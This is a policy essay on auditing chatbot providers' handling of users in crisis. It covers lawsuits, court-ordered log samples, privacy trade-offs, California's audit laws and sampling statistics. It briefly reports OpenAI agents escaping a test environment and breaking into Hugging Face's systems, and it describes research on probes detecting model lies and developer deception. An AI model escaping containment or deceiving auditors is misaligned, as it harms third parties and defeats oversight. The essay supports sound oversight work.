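Bad conversations are only indirect evidence about testing, because a well-tested product with hundreds of millions of users will still fail some users. To prove that the testing was inadequate, the states need to know what OpenAI tested before each launch, what it found and who decided to go ahead. They can demand those records if the suits survive OpenAI's early attempts to have them dismissed. It is already public that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's hard test conversations about psychosis and mania. A state could start by asking whether the company knew about that score at launch and what it was telling users at the time.

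OpenAI's reply emphasises its current safeguards and typical users. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both figures are compatible with the states' claims, since a teenager can use ChatGPT for homework and also confide in it. If 99% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

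OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger. Fortune notes that all of the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the current version is far from clearly less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests, in which parental alerts failed, give them some support. But a finding that OpenAI misled people in 2025 would not show whether its statements in 2027 were true.

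These suits also give companies a reason to be vague. A court can check a promise to alert parents within an hour more easily than a statement that models "generally perform well", because US courts often treat general praise of a product as sales talk that nobody relies on. Companies that publish precise failure rates take on more legal risk than those that publish none. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every provider to report the same kinds of figures.

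Many such cases end before a court decides whether the claims were false. For example, in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and to add child-safety measures, which ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state.

### The publishers and 20 million conversations

In a copyright case, a federal court in New York has already ordered OpenAI to give outsiders a large random sample of private ChatGPT sessions. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and the court later combined its suit with others, including several by newspapers. The newspapers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted the logs to find out how often people use it for news, which they could measure only from OpenAI's records.

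In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September. The publishers suing OpenAI asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers insisted on the whole sample, and on 7 November 2025 Wang agreed. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), she found that OpenAI had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk, given two safeguards that both sides had accepted. OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a protective order (a court order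 that limits how the parties can use evidence) would let only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts see the data. The order also forbids them from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said publicly that the demand disregarded "long-standing privacy protections". The company argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order, and that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang rejected the request in December. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, reasoning partly that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records.

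OpenAI's 99.99% figure implies that at most 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. But nobody can calculate a rate from the relevant conversations alone, and if OpenAI had chosen them, the publishers would have had to trust its search. Wang also thought that conversations without any copied articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence.

A similar order could test safety claims. If 0.05% of conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking, a sample of 20 million would contain about 10,000 such conversations, enough to measure a 1% failure rate with reasonable precision. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Government that he "absolutely" expects similar requests in the suits alleging psychological harm. But the publishers' sample would be a poor test because it contains no deleted or temporary chats, where people may confide the most, and it covers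 models that OpenAI has since replaced. The protective order also stops the publishers' experts from telling the public what else they found.

### The case for keeping conversations secret

People confide in chatbots partly because the conversations seem private. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 27% of the ChatGPT users had used it for mental health support. If users thought a lawyer or an official might read their conversations, some might say less, and some who have nobody else to tell might say nothing.

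But users in the same survey gave an average answer of 40, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), when asked whether their chats would stay private. Many people evidently confide in chatbots while doubting that their chats are private, so a modest increase in outside access might not stop them. The survey had no question about what users had held back.

Removing names does not always hide who wrote something. In 2006 AOL published 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches. A chatbot conversation can contain far more detail than a search. Tran and colleagues mention ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose owners withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details. They also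 report that the chatbot company WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024. Every additional copy of the conversations would need protection from such leaks.

State access can also be misused. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji cite reports about automatic licence-plate readers, which record where cars travel. California police officers broke state law more than 100 times by sharing this data with federal and out-of-state authorities. A Texas sheriff's office used data from across the country to look for a woman who had allegedly ended her own pregnancy. The office told reporters it was worried about her safety, although it had been considering criminal charges. Unlike a licence-plate record, a chatbot's log could show what a person planned and why. An agency could easily present a search for users at risk of suicide as concern for their welfare.

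In June 2025, shortly after the order to preserve chats, Altman proposed a legal protection he called "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. US courts generally cannot force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. Conversations with chatbots currently have no such protection, and in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude.

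What an AI privilege would block depends on who controlled it. The patient, not the therapist, decides whether to waive psychotherapy privilege, and after the patient's death the estate usually can. An AI privilege that worked the same way would not stop a family like the Raines from using their son's transcripts. But it could block a sample like the publishers', because nobody can ask millions of users for permission. Outsiders would then lose one of the few ways to test a rate claim against the provider's own records.

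The argument for psychotherapist privilege also fits chatbots less well. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected conversations with therapists partly because patients would otherwise not speak freely, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing the protection. ChatGPT's users already speak freely without a privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that exists. Therapists accept duties in exchange for their patients' trust, but OpenAI has told a court that it should not have a therapist's duty to warn people whom a patient threatens. Supporting a privilege while opposing this duty is consistent, since both positions keep conversations private, but together they would give OpenAI the protection of a therapist's records without the obligations.

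### What supervision can limit

Supporters of access reply that nobody is proposing to publish the conversations. Sampling, restricted access and a judge's supervision can each reduce exposure, and the publishers' case used all three.

Sampling protects occasional users best. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, each would have had a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. Someone with 1,000 conversations would have had a 63% chance that at least one was included, though its readers would not have been given the user's name.

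Restricted access and supervision work because the people who see the data have a lot to lose. Lawyers who misused it could face penalties from the court and their profession. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that he could not imagine the publishers' lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. The publishers said they had followed the confidentiality rules for two years without giving OpenAI cause for concern. Theft is a more realistic danger than curiosity among the lawyers, and keeping the data in a secure environment on the provider's own servers would avoid creating another copy to steal.

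Kriger also argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. Shorter retention would protect users from hackers, police and the provider, but it would destroy evidence that families and regulators need. Sampling conversations for a short time before deleting them would preserve some privacy and some evidence.

The abuses with licence-plate data happened because police could use it against the people it described. A court or regulator checking a provider's claims doesn't need that power. Legislators could forbid anyone who obtains conversations for this purpose from using them against users or passing them to the police. The DSA already requires vetted researchers to use the data only for their research, and the publishers' protective order imposes a similar limit, but a state that obtains logs with a subpoena may face looser restrictions.

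Users would still probably be uneasy. In Tran and colleagues' survey, the average scenario scored 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness, where 50 is neutral. Even when the company had asked for consent, anonymised the conversations and removed identifying details, the estimated score was only about 41. Telling people their data had been collected scored almost as high as asking them first, while saying nothing lowered the score by about four points. A judge who orders a sample could therefore require the provider to notify its users, which would cost little and not shrink the sample.

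## Independent audits and how much they need to see

An independent audit can examine a chatbot provider on a schedule, before anyone has come to harm, whereas a court can order the provider to hand over conversations only after somebody sues. In September 2026, California enacted one law requiring such audits of some chatbots that children use and two laws setting rules for auditors.

### What Adam's Law requires

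Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, according to Sen. Padilla's office. It requires a company that offers a companion chatbot to children in California to arrange an independent third-party audit. Eichen and Leong point out that a company that identifies minors and keeps them out has to follow only the rules on checking ages. The audits will therefore show little about how chatbots treat adults such as Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36.

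Under the text on GovBuddy, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's launch, whichever is later, and another is due every two years. Companies with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, which did worse than general chatbots in Liao and colleagues' tests.

Two years between audits is a long time for a product that can change models every few months. A company also needs an audit before it releases a substantial change, but only if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. A company that compared each version with the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant, could miss a series of small declines and never trigger an extra audit.

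The auditor has to report whether the company "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, which is a process claim. The policies include a crisis protocol that refers children to a hotline, and "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. The law sets no maximum failure rate. The report must document the tests of the company's safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat them, so a company could pass without anyone outside it finding out how often its chatbot fails.

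The law does not clearly give auditors access to real conversations. It entitles them to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not mention conversations in that context. An auditor could argue that checking whether a company followed its crisis protocol requires reading some of the chats where the protocol should have applied. The law also lets companies protect individual privacy by restricting copying or making auditors read material on site, which suggests that legislators expected auditors to see some personal data. A company could reply that documentation means policies, test results and internal records. The law provides no procedure for settling this disagreement.

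Auditors have the strongest case for seeing the conversations about self-harm that the law requires companies to preserve, because preserving them is one of the duties being audited. But these conversations would make a poor sample, because they leave out every child whose distress the company never noticed.

The auditor gives the report to the company, which writes its own summary. The company has 30 business days to send the summary to California's attorney general and 90 days to post a "high-level" version on its website. A company officer must attest that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", but the company may redact trade secrets and private information, and the state must keep the report confidential. GovBuddy's overview of the law mentions a yearly public report by the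 attorney general on the audits, but the final text doesn't require one.

### The two laws about auditors

Governor Newsom signed the other two laws on 9 September, the day before Adam's Law. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) calls their standards the first of their kind in the United States.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI company's compliance with California law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant role there in the subject of the audit. An auditor's staff may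 not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but under the final law they could start negotiating the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An auditor who saw no conversations would probably have to disclose that. But the report goes to the company, and Adam's Law does not require the summary for the attorney general to mention these gaps. The public might read that a company's crisis protocol passed its audit without learning that the auditor never saw the protocol in use.

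The two laws also fit together badly in the first round of audits. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit rules. AB 1405 should take effect by 1 January 2027, in which case the version that applies omits the other's requirement for the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It also leaves the detailed rules on independence to AB 1405, which applies them only to registered auditors. The first audits are due on the day that registration becomes compulsory, so a company could apparently hire an unregistered auditor in 2028 who isn't bound by the detailed independence rules in either law. Adam's Law would still require the auditor to be an "independent third-party".

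The third law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law does neither. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard under SB 813 is relevant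 evidence but does not decide the case.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, each tied to what the auditor sees.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Some honest mistakes about one system |
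| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | More mistakes, including some about the company as a whole, but probably not fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All of the model's inner workings; continuous monitoring data; any area that causes concern | Subtler mistakes and some deliberate deception |
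| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and decision-making in full | Any deception serious enough to matter |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They include self-harm among the social effects of AI that audits should examine. They note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most capable models, leave that category out.

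At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They could repeat the tests behind OpenAI's 91% score on suicide and self-harm. But the access the proposal lists for levels 1 and 2 does not include users' conversations, which are needed to check the 65% fall in bad replies that OpenAI estimated from real traffic. Unlike level 1, Adam's Law gives auditors no right to test the model with its safety classifiers switched off.

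An audit can also be accurate about one product but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. It happens when auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Adam's Law lets one audit cover a set of comparable chatbots, so it matters who decides which chatbots are comparable.

### Access, data and computing power

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to the model, and companies usually resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the benefit of deeper access with that of more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on three auditing tasks. They varied how many answers each probe received, how large it was and how far into the model's hidden layers it had access. These layers hold the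 intermediate calculations between question and answer.

The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More data helped most, reducing the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

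In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score and hidden layers added about 0.19 in total.

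The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, probes averaged 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and reached 0.98 from 3,000. Access to more layers barely improved the scores.

Measuring how often a chatbot fails people in crisis most resembles the first task, because a failure rate is also an average over outputs. An auditor with limited bargaining power should probably ask for more conversations before asking for access to the model's internals. Internals become more useful if the auditor suspects that the provider is supplying false answers, though a chatbot's written replies offer far more clues to this than a yes or a no would.

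The evidence for this is indirect. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and no task involved a person in distress. Goyal and colleagues also found that lie detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lies they had not seen in training, even with the most data and access. An auditor's classifier for suicidal messages could fail in the same way if its training examples came mostly from people who state their intentions openly.

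### How many conversations an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor reads n crisis conversations and finds no failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a chatbot fails in fewer than 0.1% of crisis conversations, an auditor has to read about 3,000 of them without finding a failure.

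If the auditor finds failures, the sample has to be larger to support the same conclusion.

| Bad replies found | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

A good chatbot can easily fail this test through bad luck. If its true failure rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. A fairer test would use 20,000 conversations and allow up to 12 failures. The same chatbot would pass that test about 79% of the time.

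OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation in a given week that includes explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an auditor would have to draw about 2 million users at random to find 3,000 such users. If reading one user's week took ten minutes, reading all 2 million would take one person about 170 working years. It would also expose nearly 2 million people whose conversations have nothing to do with suicide.

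The auditor therefore has to let software choose what to read, and the provider's classifier is the obvious candidate because it has already sorted the conversations. The result then depends on the classifier's recall. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 conversations that the classifier flagged as crises and finds no failures. If the classifier misses 10% of crises, and the chatbot handles a fifth of those badly, the true failure rate among crises is about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% limit the audit seemed to prove.

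### Finding what the classifier missed

An auditor could estimate how many crises the provider's classifier misses by running a second classifier over the same conversations. Suppose clinicians confirm 900 crises among the provider's flags and 800 among the auditor's, with 720 in both. The auditor's classifier found 720 of the provider's 900, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all crises, there were 1,000 in total, so the provider's classifier caught 90% of them and both classifiers missed 20.

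This calculation assumes that the two classifiers miss different people. If both overlook someone who only hints at a plan, the true total is higher than the estimate. A second classifier built by a different team, and trained on indirect messages that clinicians wrote, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Running it on 20 million conversations, ten for each of 2 million users, would cost about $10,000 at the 2024 price of Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations. The software could run on the provider's own servers, perhaps in sealed hardware, so that no copies of the chats leave the company.

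An auditor can check for missed cases without relying on any classifier by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers read the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and found no crisis, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of unflagged users were in crisis. If the provider's classifier had correctly flagged 0.15% of all users, it would then have found at least 83% of the cases. But strangers would have to read 10,000 people's conversations to establish this. The auditor could learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from users who scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases are most likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

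The auditor could also plant test conversations. Clinicians could write 300 crisis conversations, and testers could hold them through ordinary accounts. If the provider's classifier flagged 270, its recall on such conversations would be about 90%, probably between 87% and 93%. Unlike reading unflagged chats, this doesn't expose anyone's private conversations. It has the same weaknesses as other tests with invented users and new accounts.

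Testers can also use the planted conversations to check whether the provider handed over everything. If the provider secretly removed 1% of its records at random before the audit, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 planted conversations was missing. A provider that removed only the worst conversations would be harder to catch, but the testers would have their own copies of any planted conversations that went badly and could check whether those were still in the records.

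The auditor would need to warn somebody at the provider, because an employee who believed a planted crisis was real might call the police. The person warned could then tip off colleagues. To prevent this, an outside duty officer could hold the list of test accounts and answer queries about individual alerts. The auditor could give the provider a cryptographic commitment to the list at the start and reveal the list at the end, so that neither side could later dispute which accounts were tests.

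### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the access

Under Adam's Law, the company arranges its own audit, so it can choose the auditor and will normally pay. Under AB 1405, an auditor can accept reasonable payment for an audit and still count as independent. But an auditor who wants to be hired again in two years has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

This kind of arrangement failed badly at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system, and TÜV approved the system year after year. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported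 unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that its own task was to check the company's procedures, not the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there were signs of a problem. EU rules now require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

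An auditor under Adam's Law would have rights similar to TÜV's, with access to documents but no explicit right to examine records of what the product did. Chatbot auditors have one advantage, since they can open an ordinary account and test the product without warning, but this doesn't give them access to the provider's logs.

When outside investigators need a company's consent, their access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

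Auditors also depend on the company's employees, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him that the issue was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. All three reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

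Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may legitimately limit what its staff disclose, and a researcher could break those limits while helping an evaluator in good faith. But the effect on future audits depends partly on what other employees believe happened. If they think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an evaluator, they will say less in the interviews that audits at level 2 or above rely on. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but it has no equivalent protection for the audited company's staff. Other whistleblower laws may cover some of them.

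Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a regulator could choose the auditor and pay it with a levy on the industry. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, though, and few people understand both language models and suicidal crises.

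Goyal and colleagues describe a related choice between a few evaluators with extensive access inside companies and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Insiders could find problems that outsiders would miss, but the company can usually end their access. When a US-listed company dismisses its financial auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. California's new laws have no such rule for chatbot companies, so after two years a provider could replace an auditor that had criticized it and not tell the public why.
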